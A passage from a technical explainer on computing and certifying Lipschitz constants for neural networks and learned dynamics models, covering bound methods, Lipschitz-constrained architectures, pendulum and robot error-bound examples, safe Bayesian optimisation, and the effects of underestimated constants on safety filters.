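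Two networks that compute the same function can have very different Lipschitz bounds. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) builds networks that approximate x² and whose exact Lipschitz constants can be computed. One of the tested bounds was exact for one way of writing the function as a network, but grew linearly with network size for another. All the other bounds grew exponentially in the second case.

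### Why exact computation is hard

Scaman and Virmaux proved in 2018 that computing L* is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential computing time in the worst case. The difficulty already appears in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a single output. Each neuron has a vector v_i, its row of input weights multiplied by its output weight. The gradient at any input is the sum of the vectors of the neurons that are switched on there, so L* is the length of the longest such sum.

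For example, let the three vectors be (3, 0), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2), with output weights of 1 and no biases. A greedy search that starts with the longest vector, (3, 0), would stop at 3, because adding either of the others makes the sum shorter. But the other two add up to (−4, 0), and their neurons are both on when the first input is negative and the second is zero, so L* is 4. With 50 neurons there can be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations to compare.

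Jordan and Dimakis (2020) compute exact constants for a limited region with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here these variables represent whether each neuron is on or off. The solver can often rule out many combinations at once, but the worst case still takes exponential time.

The number of inputs matters as much as the number of neurons. In a space with d inputs, n neurons in one hidden layer create at most

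1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 + … + C(n, d)

linear regions, where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d of the n neurons. The delivery robot's model has three inputs: position, velocity and acceleration. With 100 neurons, this gives at most 166,751 regions, few enough for a laptop to compute the gradient in each. With twelve inputs, the limit is about 10¹⁵. Exact computation is therefore realistic for some small dynamics models, although further hidden layers divide the regions again.

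### Splitting the semidefinite program

Xue and colleagues' chordal method splits LipSDP's large matrix into smaller ones, but the solver must still handle them all together. ECLipsE processes the layers one at a time.

It starts with M = I, the identity matrix. At each hidden layer it chooses a diagonal multiplier matrix T and computes

M_new = 2T − T W M⁻¹ Wᵀ T,

where W is the weight matrix in front of that layer. The next layer uses M_new in place of M. If every M has only positive eigenvalues, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_out M⁻¹ W_outᵀ is a valid Lipschitz constant, where W_out is the last weight matrix.

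This recursion would return LipSDP's bound if it used LipSDP's optimal multipliers. But ECLipsE must choose each T before processing the later layers, and it takes only the next weight matrix into account. In the table, its bound is 1.3 times LipSDP's at five layers and 4.2 times at 25, though its computing time grows only linearly with depth.

GLipSDP, a reformulation that Pauli and colleagues published in 2024, gave exactly the same bounds as LipSDP on all 20 small networks that Xu and Sivaranjani tested. On a network with 25 layers of 40 neurons, it took half as long as LipSDP. But it exceeded the one-hour limit on networks with 30 or more layers once each layer had 80 neurons.

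Fazlyab and colleagues' shortcut of bounding groups of layers separately and multiplying the results gives looser bounds. Xu and Sivaranjani applied it to random networks with 60 neurons per layer, in groups of ten layers. The product was 2.2 times the GLipSDP bound at 30 layers and 8.8 times at 70.

### Bounds without a solver

ECLipsE-Fast avoids semidefinite programs by computing s, the largest eigenvalue of W M⁻¹ Wᵀ, and setting T = I/s. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* points out that T = (c/s)·I works for every c strictly between 0 and 2, because the term subtracted in the recursion is then at most c·T, which is less than 2T.

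The best c depends on the network. For relu(x) + relu(−x), the bound is √(2/c), which is 1.41 for c = 1 and 1.003 for c = 1.99. For the single neuron relu(x), the bound is 1/√(c(2 − c)), which is exact for c = 1 but rises to 7.1 for c = 1.99. Since every allowed c gives a valid bound, an engineer can try many values and keep the smallest bound.

The paper adds variants that choose a different multiplier for each neuron, for example from the row sums of W M⁻¹ Wᵀ. These variants add almost no computation, but the gains are small. On four trained three-layer networks, the best variant lowered the ECLipsE-Fast bound by 3 to 8%. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, it lowered the bound from 74.57 to 67.64.

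The freedom in c also makes the recursion less sensitive to errors in the eigenvalue computation. If power iteration underestimates s by less than half, T is still allowed, because the error has the same effect as choosing a larger c. The last eigenvalue still needs a rigorous upper limit because it gives the bound itself.

Another cheap method splits each activation function into a linear part and a remainder, which control engineers call a loop transformation. ReLU equals a/2 + |a|/2, and the remainder |a|/2 never has a slope steeper than 1/2. For one hidden layer, with W₀ and W₁ as in the norm product, this gives the bound

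½‖W₁W₀‖ + ½‖W₁‖·‖W₀‖.

For relu(x) + relu(−x), the product W₁W₀ is zero, so the bound is 1, the same as LipSDP's. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) describes the technique as a bridge between the norm product and LipSDP. With one hidden layer, this bound is never less than half the norm product.

### Rescaling the neurons

The norm product is loose partly because it depends on how scale is split between layers, which is arbitrary. Suppose two ReLU neurons both receive x. The first has an input weight of 10 and an output weight of 0.1, and the second has 0.1 and 10. Together they compute 2·relu(x), so L* is 2, but the norm product is about 100. Dividing a neuron's input weight and bias by a positive number and multiplying its output weight by the same number does not change the function. Rescaling both neurons this way so that all four weights are 1 reduces the norm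 product to 2.

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* uses a standard optimiser to search for the best scaling. On the three-layer digit network, this lowered the norm product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE reached 17.88 but took almost five minutes. Rescaling therefore achieved more than half of ECLipsE's reduction in about a tenth of the time. The scaled bound also holds for other activation functions whose slopes stay between −1 and 1, because the scaling factors cancel in the Jacobian.

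Rescaling cannot tighten the bound if the network's large weights can never affect its output. The paper's example is y = relu(1000x) followed by relu(−1000y). Since y is never negative, the output is always zero, but the norm product stays at one million under every scaling.

### Bounds restricted to the guarantee domain

All the bounds so far hold on the whole input space, but a safety proof needs them only on the guarantee domain. In a smaller region, each neuron receives a smaller range of inputs, which can narrow the limits on its slope. A tanh neuron whose input stays between 1 and 2 has a slope between 0.07 and 0.42, instead of between 0 and 1. Narrower limits can lower the LipSDP bound and never raise it.

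Xu and Sivaranjani find these ranges layer by layer. Within a ball of radius r, a neuron's input differs from its value at the centre by at most L_i·r, where L_i bounds the slope from the network's input to that neuron. Narrow slope limits in the early layers make L_i smaller in the later ones.

One test of local bounds used a random network with five layers of 128 leaky ReLU neurons (slope 0.01 for negative inputs). The norm product was 67. The most accurate local bound was 12.2 for a ball of radius 5, 9.2 for radius 1, 0.95 for radius 1/25 and 0.235 for radius 1/625. The last value equals the gradient norm at the centre to three decimals, so it is nearly tight. Once the ball is so small that no neuron can switch between its two slopes, the network is affine there, and the bound is exact.

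A guarantee domain is usually much larger than such a ball. If balls cover a convex domain, the largest of their local bounds is valid for the whole domain, because the segment between any two points can be cut into pieces that each lie in one ball. But the number of balls needed grows quickly as their radius shrinks. On a regular grid, 32 balls of radius 1 cover a five-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, but covering it with balls of radius 1/25 takes about 17 million.

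A filter could instead compute a new local bound around the current state at every step. Xu and Sivaranjani's closed-form version took 0.04 seconds for the network with five layers of 40 neurons, which would fit within the delivery robot's time step of a tenth of a second. On a ball of radius 1, it gave a bound of 7.89, only slightly tighter than the 8.69 from ECLipsE-Fast. The local bound is valid only while the robot's possible states and controls stay in the ball.

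Some of the slope limits printed in the paper are wrong. For a tanh neuron with inputs from −1 to 2, the formula gives a largest slope of 0.42, although tanh has a slope of 1 at zero. For ELU, an activation function that curves smoothly below zero, the lower limit is too high for negative inputs. A bound computed with these limits could fall below L*. The largest reductions, with local bounds more than ten million times smaller than LipSDP's, come from ELU networks, so it is worth checking the limits in the code before relying on those results. The ReLU and leaky ReLU results do not depend on these formulas.

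Slope limits based on ranges can also be used during training, as in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025). The ranges depend on the weights, so limits computed before a training step may no longer be valid after it.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound divides the domain only where necessary, which saves the computation that a uniformly fine division would spend where the network is flat. It computes an upper bound for each region, splits the region with the largest bound, and repeats. At every stage, the largest bound among the current regions is valid for the whole convex domain, so the engineer can stop at any time. The gap between that bound and the largest gradient norm found so far limits how much tighter the bound can get.

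For relu(x) − relu(x), splitting the input interval once makes the bound exact. On the whole interval from −1 to 1, each neuron can have any slope from 0 to 1, so the bound is 1. After a split at zero, both neurons have slope 0 in the left half and slope 1 in the right half. The slopes cancel in each half, which proves that L* is 0, whereas LipSDP gave a bound of 1.

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) applies branch and bound to larger ReLU networks. The method bounds the Jacobian over each region by working backwards through the network, as backpropagation does. Where ReLU has a kink, at zero, it uses the Clarke Jacobian, which includes every slope between 0 and 1.

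The method measures vectors by their largest entry, so its result must be converted before it can be used in a proof in the Euclidean norm. Multiplying by the square root of the number of outputs is always valid. For a model with six outputs, this factor is 2.45, which can cancel part of the gain.

The number of regions can grow exponentially in the worst case. This matters less for a model with few inputs, where a modest number of splits may fix most of the neurons. A semidefinite program can also supply the bound inside such a search. In October 2026, Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler combined a semidefinite program with an exponential-time algorithm to reduce the looseness caused by ignoring biases.

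### Building the constant into the network

Engineers can choose a model's Lipschitz constant before training it. The simplest way is spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm during training. The product of the norms is then 1, and multiplying the output by γ gives a network with Lipschitz constant γ. The method estimates the norms by power iteration, which can underestimate them, so the trained network still needs a rigorous check.

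Spectral normalisation can restrict a network more than a Lipschitz bound of 1 requires. For example, the network relu(x) + relu(−x) equals |x|, which already has L* = 1. Its two weight matrices each have norm √2, and dividing both by that norm turns |x| into |x|/2.

Other architectures limit the layers' Lipschitz constants with less unnecessary shrinking. Luo and colleagues describe the Cayley transform, which turns any skew-symmetric matrix B (one with Bᵀ = −B) into an orthogonal matrix (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹. Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths, so they don't shrink inputs in any direction. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* combines layers of Lipschitz constant 1 into a network with a chosen constant γ. It then subtracts the network's output at zero, which makes the output for a zero input exactly zero and leaves the constant unchanged.

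Convex potential layers suit models that predict a change in the state. Such a layer computes

z − (2/‖W‖²) · W relu(Wᵀz + b),

which has 1 as a Lipschitz constant for every W and b. With a single variable, W = 1 and b = 0, it gives z − 2·relu(z) = −|z|. Adding the constants of the two terms would give 3.

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* adds the norm product to the training loss as a penalty, and raises the penalty's weight when the product is above the target. It also replaces each ReLU with a cosine and a sine, which together preserve small distances, so no neuron stops responding to its input. The norm product moves back and forth across the target during training, so the engineer must save a version of the network whose product is below it.

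The paper compares six methods on handwritten digits, with target Lipschitz constants from 10 to 100. The cosine and sine network had the lowest training loss at the seven highest targets, and convex potential layers did at the three lowest. Lowering the target from 100 to 10 increased the training loss of Sandwich, an architecture derived from LipSDP, about 20,000-fold. Yet test accuracy stayed between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target.

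This small loss of accuracy says little about dynamics models. A classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score, so it can shrink all its scores without changing its answers. A dynamics model has to predict the actual next state. Suppose the true next states for two inputs a distance D apart differ by s·D, and the learned model has Lipschitz constant γ, with γ < s. Its two predictions differ by at most γ·D, so at least one of them is wrong by

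(s − γ)·D/2 or more.

More training data cannot remove this error.

The paper also recommends a constant of at most 1 for learned dynamical systems, because this keeps them stable over many steps. But the true dynamics of some machines have a larger constant. When the delivery robot coasts for a tenth of a second, its position changes by 0.1 times its velocity and its velocity stays the same. This map has L* ≈ 1.051 in the Euclidean norm. If two states are about 7 metres and 7 m/s apart, a distance of 10 in this norm, a model with Lipschitz constant 1 must be wrong by at least 0.25 for one of them.

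A different norm can reduce this conflict. If the norm weights velocity ten times as heavily, L* for the coasting robot falls to about 1.005. In a separate experiment, the same paper trains such a norm together with a network that compresses and reconstructs images of digits, while limiting the network's constant to 1. The cosine and sine network's reconstruction error was 12 to 24% lower than with principal component analysis, the best affine method. The other architectures did about as well as principal component analysis or worse. Engineers who use a trained norm for a dynamics model must also use it for the covering radius and the safety margin.

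### Attention layers

Standard attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant, so there is no global bound to tighten. For each input vector, or token, the layer computes a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on dot products between tokens, so they can change very quickly when tokens are large.

Suppose a dot-product self-attention layer has all its learned weights equal to 1, and its input is three one-dimensional tokens with values 0, a and −a. At this input, the first token's output changes at a rate of (1 + 2a²)/3 with respect to that token's value. This rate is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100.

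The Lipschitz constant of a dot-product self-attention layer is finite on a bounded domain, but it can grow with the square of the largest allowed token norm. Engineers can limit the inputs and certify the layer for that range, or they can change the layer. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* changes it by computing the attention weights from distances between tokens instead of dot products.

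## Bounding the true dynamics and assembling the error bound

Certified network bounds describe only the learned model g. The safety margin usually depends on the model error f − g, so the engineer also needs information about the true dynamics f. The simplest bound on f − g adds a constant for f to one for g, which the triangle inequality justifies:

‖(f − g)(z₁) − (f − g)(z₂)‖ ≤ ‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖ + ‖g(z₁) − g(z₂)‖ ≤ (L_f + L_g)‖z₁ − z₂‖.

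For a good model, this sum is often far larger than the Lipschitz constant of f − g. If f(z) = 2z and g(z) = 1.98z, the sum is 3.98, but f − g = 0.02z has a constant of only 0.02. If the model is perfect (g = f), the sum is still 2L_f, so better training hardly lowers this bound.

### A pendulum with uncertain length and damping

The equations of motion often give a much better bound. Let θ be a pendulum's angle from hanging, ω its angular velocity and u the angular acceleration that a motor adds. Suppose that one time step of 0.1 seconds follows

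θ⁺ = θ + 0.1ω,

ω⁺ = ω + 0.1(−(9.81/ℓ) sin θ − cω + u).

The engineer knows only that the length ℓ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 metres and the damping c between 0.1 and 0.3 per second. The Jacobian of f has the rows

(1, 0.1, 0) and (−(0.981/ℓ) cos θ, 1 − 0.1c, 0.1).

Over all angles and allowed parameters, the absolute values of these entries are at most 1, 0.1 and 0 in the first row, and 1.09, 0.99 and 0.1 in the second. The matrix of these limits has norm 1.71, and no matrix whose entries stay within the limits has a larger norm, so L_f = 1.71 is valid. The norm reaches this value for the shortest, least damped pendulum when it is upright.

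Now let g be the same equations with ℓ = 1 and c = 0.2. Its constant is 1.63, so the sum is 3.33. Subtracting the two Jacobians first gives a different picture. The angle update and the effect of the motor cancel, and only two entries remain. The first is at most 0.1 × (9.81/0.9 − 9.81) = 0.109 in absolute value, and the second at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Hence

L = √(0.109² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.11

is a valid constant for f − g, about 30 times smaller than the sum. With a covering radius of 0.05, the term L·b in the error bound is 0.0055 instead of 0.17. To get the same term from the sum, the engineer would need a covering radius 30 times smaller, which takes roughly 28,000 times as many data points in three dimensions. Measuring the length to within 5 centimetres instead of 10 halves the constant again, to 0.053, without any new transitions.

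If g is a neural network, its Jacobian has no such convenient formula, but the engineer can bound the difference region by region. Over the full circle, the entry with cos θ ranges from −1.09 to 1.09 for f and from −0.981 to 0.981 for g, so using only these ranges gives a bound of 2.07 on the difference. Within a slice of 0.1 radians, both entries vary little, and using their ranges in each slice gives a bound of about 0.15 over the whole circle. Slices of 0.01 radians reduce this to 0.11.

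Alternatively, the model can keep the known equations and use a network N to learn only a correction. If g is the nominal pendulum plus N, the Lipschitz constant of f − g is at most 0.11 + L_N. With a certified bound of 0.05 on L_N, the total is 0.16. Adding the constants loosens the bound only slightly here because the nominal model's error and N both have small Lipschitz constants.

All these numbers are valid only if the equations have the right form. If the real pendulum also has air drag of −kω|ω|, with k at most 0.02 and speeds up to 8 radians per second, the drag term's slope is at most 2 × 0.02 × 8 = 0.32. That adds 0.032 to the second entry and raises L to about 0.12. A bent rod or a loose bearing would need its own term.

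### Searching a box with interval arithmetic

For larger systems, a computer can find the limits. *Nonlinear Dynamic Systems Parameterization Using Interval-Based Global Optimization* (Nugroho, Taha and Hoang, 2020) uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of numbers. If x lies between 1 and 2, then x² lies between 1 and 4, and subtracting the ranges puts x² − x between −1 and 3. The true range is 0 to 2. The limits from interval arithmetic are valid, but they can be loose because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. Splitting the interval at 1.5 lowers the upper limit from 3 to 2.5, and further splits bring it closer to 2.

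Their algorithm applies branch and bound, the splitting method described earlier for networks, to a formula for the size of the Jacobian. The upper limit it returns is a proven bound as long as the computer rounds outwards. The method requires a box-shaped domain and continuously differentiable equations. The constants also apply only to pairs of states under the same control, so a proof that covers unrecorded controls needs an additional constant for those controls.

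One test case is a model of traffic density on a highway with 301 segments, including ramps. The algorithm gave a bound of 1.4357 for the nonlinear part, compared with 1.5919 from an earlier analytical formula. Evaluating the same expression at 10,000 well-spread points gave about 0.91, 37% too low. The full search took 152 seconds. Nugroho and colleagues reduced this to 0.02 seconds, with the same bound, by using the fact that the 301 equations have only five different forms.

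Yet 1.4357 is far above L*. The algorithm maximises the Frobenius norm because that norm has a simple formula, whereas L* depends on the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm adds up contributions from every segment, so it grows with the length of the highway. An uncertified search for the largest spectral norm found 0.133 for nearly every highway length.

A short calculation confirms that the true value is near this. Each equation contains at most three densities, each density appears in at most two equations, and no entry of the Jacobian exceeds 0.0626 in magnitude. The squared spectral norm is at most the largest absolute row sum times the largest absolute column sum, so L* is at most 0.0626 × √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.153, whatever the length of the highway. By contrast, the interval bound of 32.35 for a four-state synchronous generator was within 0.1% of the largest spectral norm found. An engineer should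 therefore check which norm the software maximises before buying more computing time.

### Limits on force and speed

A physical limit gives a Lipschitz constant when it bounds a slope, as the speed limit does for air drag. A limit on the size of a force does not, because the force could still vary abruptly from place to place. But it can still be used in the error bound. If forces missing from the model never exceed 2 newtons, they change the velocity of a 10-kilogram robot by at most 0.02 m/s in a tenth of a second, and the engineer can add that amount directly to the velocity error bound. More data won't shrink this term, but that hardly matters if it is already small.

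### Contact, friction and switching

Some common effects leave f without a finite Lipschitz constant. If the robot bounces off a rigid wall, two almost identical starting positions can lead to final velocities in opposite directions, because one results in a collision just before the end of the time step and the other does not. A rubber bumper makes the constant finite but large. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 10 kilograms, the final velocity can change by √(10,000/10) ≈ 32 m/s per metre of starting position.

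Dry friction makes the acceleration discontinuous, because the force jumps when the velocity changes sign, but the velocity after a fixed time step can still be a Lipschitz function of the current velocity. For example, if friction decelerates a sliding robot at 2 m/s², a robot with velocity v ≥ 0 has velocity max(0, v − 0.2) a tenth of a second later. The slope of this function never exceeds 1.

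Static friction causes a jump. Suppose a 10-kilogram robot needs a push of 20 newtons to start moving, but friction drops to 15 newtons once it slides. The robot stays at rest if the push is just below 20 newtons, but reaches 0.05 m/s within the time step if the push is just above that. Gear changes and other switches between modes can cause similar jumps.

If the engineer can bound the total jump between any two inputs by J, the model error at distance d from a data point is at most L·d + J + e, where L describes the dynamics without the jumps. For the static friction above, J is 0.05 m/s. The engineer can also exclude the states where jumps occur from the guarantee domain, for instance by keeping the robot away from the wall.

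### Lipschitz constants or kernel norms

Safe Bayesian optimisation has produced a debate about which smoothness assumptions engineers can justify. These methods tune a machine's settings, such as controller gains, by trying them out, and must avoid settings whose performance falls below a threshold. The unknown function h maps settings to performance. A popular method, SafeOpt, models h with a Gaussian process, which provides a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ for each setting x. Its safety relies on the bound

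|h(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x), where β = B + a term for the noise.

B must be at least the norm of h in the function space defined by the process's kernel. The kernel is the formula for how strongly the process's values at two settings are related. Roughly, the norm is large for functions that are large or vary quickly.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reviewed the known formulas for this norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a value for B. They argue that a Lipschitz constant is easier to justify because it limits a rate of change. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, name physical knowledge and high-fidelity simulation as possible sources for such a constant. Simulation is the weaker source because slopes sampled in a simulator only estimate the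 simulator's own constant.

Their algorithm, LoSBO, still uses a Gaussian process to choose promising settings, but uses a Lipschitz constant L and a noise bound E to determine which settings are safe. After measuring performance y at one setting, it accepts another at distance d only if y − E − L·d is at least the safety threshold. This expression is Milanese and Novara's lower envelope for a single measurement.

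Fiedler and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, running each method 10,000 times per function. The first row of the table sets β to 2 without a proof, which is a common shortcut.

| Method | Runs not started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% |
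| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% |

Both methods were safe when their assumptions held, but safety restricted SafeOpt much more. Even with the correct norm, it failed to start in nearly a third of the runs, and doubling B more than doubled that share. The experiment does not show that the Lipschitz constant is easier to obtain than the norm bound, because LoSBO's constant was computed from the test function itself, as the steepest slope on a fine grid multiplied by 1.1. The experiment also did not include runs of LoSBO with a constant that was too small.

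SafeOpt also depends on the kernel, including its length scale, the distance over which values stay related. When the length scale was four times too large, unsafe runs reappeared even though B was supposedly correct. The reported rates, 12.57% over all functions and 9.43% for the worst one, cannot both be right, but either would be far above the 1% the method was meant to allow.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, reply that the Lipschitz constant and the noise bound are unknown too, and that estimating the constant is "similarly nontrivial" to estimating the norm. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, had already called it a delicate problem. Both groups prefer to estimate B from data. The 2025 version generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings up to noise, computes their norms and uses one of the largest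 as the estimate. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low for two.

The guarantee assumes that the norm of the real function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the real function's distribution and that the assumption amounts to a prior belief about the function. Their test favours the assumption because they built the 200 test functions in much the same way as the random ones.

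Data alone determine neither a function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) nor its Lipschitz constant, since a bump between measurements can raise both. But this does not answer the argument of Fiedler and colleagues, who want the Lipschitz constant to come from outside knowledge and reject estimating it because every measurement used would already have to be safe. A norm bound is also the stronger assumption. For the widely used squared exponential kernel, scaled to equal 1 at distance zero, a norm of at most B implies a Lipschitz constant of B divided by the length scale. The converse is false, since |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but no finite norm in that kernel's RKHS.

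Outside knowledge is easier to apply to one-step dynamics than to the performance functions in this debate. Take the system x⁺ = ax, starting from x = 1. The slope of one step with respect to the state is a. After 1,000 steps the state is a¹⁰⁰⁰, and its slope with respect to the setting a is about 0.04 at a = 0.99 and about 20 million at a = 1.01. An engineer might easily bound the first slope but have no useful bound on the second. The case for Lipschitz constants is therefore stronger for f than for the tuning problems that prompted it.

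### Constants from a Gaussian-process prior

A Gaussian process also gives a Lipschitz constant with a stated probability, if one treats the unknown function as a random draw from the prior. With the squared exponential kernel, amplitude a and length scale w, the slope at any one point is normally distributed with standard deviation a/w, so its magnitude at that point is at most 1.96a/w with 95% probability.

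A Lipschitz constant must bound the slope everywhere at once. The probability that the slope exceeds a level somewhere on an interval is at most the probability that it does so at the left end plus the expected number of times it crosses the level afterwards, which Rice's formula gives. On an interval ten length scales long, the slope of a function of one variable is at most 3.1a/w everywhere with at least 95% probability. With a = 1 and w = 0.5, this gives a Lipschitz constant of 6.2.

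The probability is over functions drawn from the prior, and the constant is inversely proportional to the assumed length scale w. If the correct w is 0.25, the same calculation gives 12.4. Fitting w to the data reintroduces the earlier problem. Dry readings from the corridor suggest a long length scale, which makes an undetected wet patch one metre long extremely improbable under the prior. Fiedler and colleagues mention a 2019 proposal by Lederer and colleagues to build error bounds from probabilistic Lipschitz constants, but consider it unsuitable for SafeOpt-type methods, which treat the function as fixed.

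### What an overestimate costs

In the delivery robot's ten-step example, ε = 0.05 and L_g = 1.1 gave an error bound of about 0.80. If the engineer can certify only L_g = 2, the bound becomes

0.05 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 0.05 × 1,023 ≈ 51.

A filter with this margin would block every movement of the robot. In the example, the covering radius is 0.05 and the recorded error is 0.01. Doubling the Lipschitz constant of the model error from 0.8 to 1.6 raises ε only to 0.09 and, with L_g = 1.1, the ten-step bound only to about 1.4.

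The table shows what different changes achieve, starting from L_g = 2.

| Change | Error bound at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 51 |
| Eight times as much data, halving the covering radius | 31 |
| Unlimited data, so that only the recorded error remains | 10 |
| L_g certified at 1.5 | 5.7 |
| L_g certified at 1.1 | 0.80 |
| Four steps instead of ten | 0.75 |
| Feedback that lowers the constant to 0.9 | 0.33 |

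More data reduce only ε, so they cannot compensate for a loose L_g. Once L_g is reasonable, more data help, especially if they come from where the machine will go. In simulations of a vehicle with six states, Huang and colleagues could certify 49% of the safe plans along a corridor using 25 transitions recorded there, and 98% using 400. For plans from a learned policy, recording the 400 points in the regions that the policy visits instead raised the certified share from 69.5% to 97.1%.

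Tightening L_g with the network methods described earlier requires only more computing time, so it is the natural first step. A shorter horizon is just as effective, but the robot must be able to stop within it, which lowers its speed limit. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it can stop from 2 m/s in ten steps but only from 0.8 m/s in four.

If the engineer halves every side of the guarantee domain and collects the same number of grid points inside it, the covering radius also halves. The Lipschitz constants may fall too. For the nominal pendulum, with angular velocity measured in units of 3.13 radians per second, L_g with respect to the state is 1.30 over the full circle but 1.06 within 30 degrees of hanging. The lower constant reduces the ten-step error bound from 43ε to 13ε, but the engineer must then prove that the pendulum stays within 30 degrees of hanging.

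Feedback helps because it can pull nearby states together, but an ordinary Lipschitz constant may fail to register this. It limits how fast a rate can change without regard to sign. A one-sided Lipschitz constant γ keeps the sign. For a system ẋ = F(x), it requires

(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≤ γ‖x − y‖²,

where the dot is the inner product. The left side is half the rate at which the squared distance between the two states changes, so the distance after a time t is at most e^(γt) times its initial value. If γ is negative, the states approach each other.

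Nugroho and colleagues give the example F(x) = −x³ − 100x. Between −1 and 1, its ordinary Lipschitz constant is 103, and γ = −100 is a valid one-sided constant. Over a step of 0.01 seconds, the ordinary constant allows the distance between two states to grow by a factor of 2.8, while the one-sided constant guarantees that it shrinks to 37% or less. With ε = 0.05, the first factor gives a ten-step error bound of more than 800, and the second gives a bound below 0.08 for any number of steps. Nugroho and colleagues also provide interval-based formulas for γ, but the simplest one uses the Frobenius norm and can never give a negative value.

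Coordinatewise constants also avoid the need for equally dense data in every coordinate. For the pendulum, the only non-zero limits on the slopes of f − g are for the next angular velocity, 0.109 with respect to the angle and 0.01 with respect to the current angular velocity. The limit for the control is zero, so transitions recorded at one motor setting are equally informative about all the others. The data can also be spaced about eleven times farther apart in angular velocity than in angle for the same effect on the bound.

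The same idea lets us bound position and velocity errors separately over several steps. Suppose the delivery robot's model updates the position exactly, by 0.1 times the velocity, but can add up to 0.05 m/s of velocity error at each step. After ten steps, the velocity is off by at most 0.5 m/s and the position by at most 0.1 × (0 + 0.05 + … + 0.45) = 0.225 metres. With a single Euclidean constant of 1.051, the bound on the combined error is 0.63, so the filter would have to allow for 0.63 metres of position error.

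## What happens when the constant is too small

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers declare L = 0.8 for the model error. As in the earlier example, the covering radius is 0.05 and the largest recorded error is 0.01, so the error bound ε is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.05. The controller proposes an acceleration, and the predicted next state lies 0.06 inside the boundary of the states from which braking still works. The filter passes the command because this margin exceeds ε. If L* is 2.4, the error may be as large as 2.4 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.13, and the robot may end up 0.07 beyond the boundary.

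The calculation is correct and the theorem behind it is true, but the theorem guarantees nothing when L is too small. The filter computes ε from the declared constant L and never uses the true constant L*, so its log shows the same comparison, 0.06 against 0.05, whether L* is 0.8 or 2.4.

A fallback inside the filter does not help if its trigger depends on the same constant. The filter in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* switches to a conservative control, or retrains its policy, when the predicted deviation exceeds the safety margin. It computes that deviation from its local Lipschitz constants, so if they are too small, it can underestimate the deviation and fail to start the fallback.

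The robot's margin is too small by (L* − L)·b, here 1.6 × 0.05 = 0.08. Collecting more data shrinks this shortfall but also leads the filter to accept commands with less clearance. Halving the covering radius reduces the filter's margin from 0.05 to 0.03, so it starts to pass commands with a clearance of 0.04, although the error may still reach 0.07.

The gap grows over several steps. With L_g = 1.1, the filter allows for an error of 0.80 after ten steps, but the error may reach 2.07. Underestimating L_g is just as harmful. If ε = 0.05 is correct but the true L_g is 1.3 instead of 1.1, the ten-step error may reach 2.13.

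### A void guarantee is not yet an accident

The robot leaves the safe set only if it enters a region where the model error is large, has little clearance there, and the error pushes it towards the wall. An error of 0.13 that stops the robot early does no harm. A filter whose constant is too small can therefore run for years without an accident.

Experiments by Fiedler and colleagues give some idea of the difference, although they concern the error bands of Gaussian processes. With the unproved scaling β = 2, the band failed to contain the whole function in 27% of a million simulated data sets. In the runs described earlier, SafeOpt used the same scaling but tried an unsafe setting in only 3.95% of cases. The comparison is rough because the two experiments collected their data differently.

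The 27% is an average with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, so the band failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others. Engineers usually have one kind of machine and don't know which of these functions it resembles, so the band's success on other machines is weak evidence that it will hold on theirs.

### A certifier that takes the constant as given

Huang and colleagues tested both valid and false constants in August 2026. Their certifier, ForeReach, receives a fixed sequence of controls and decides before the machine moves whether the plan is safe. It also needs the model g, some recorded transitions, a noise bound, and a matrix of declared constants, with one entry for each pair of error component and input component. It then proceeds as follows:

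1. Subtract the model's prediction from each recorded next state to obtain the recorded errors. Decline the plan if any two of them contradict the declared constants.
2. Combine the set of possible current states with the next control. Decline the plan if this set leaves the guarantee domain.
3. Bound the model error over the whole set with upper and lower envelopes, using the point of the set that is farthest from each recorded transition.
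4. Pass the set through the model and enlarge it by the possible errors. Return to step 2 until the plan ends.
5. Certify the plan if none of the sets touches an obstacle.

Together the sets form the tube from the trilemma. If the matrix is valid, the tube contains the machine's real path. The matrix also keeps the tube narrow. When Huang and colleagues replaced the matrix with a single constant for the vehicle described below, every plan left the guarantee domain and ForeReach certified none of them.

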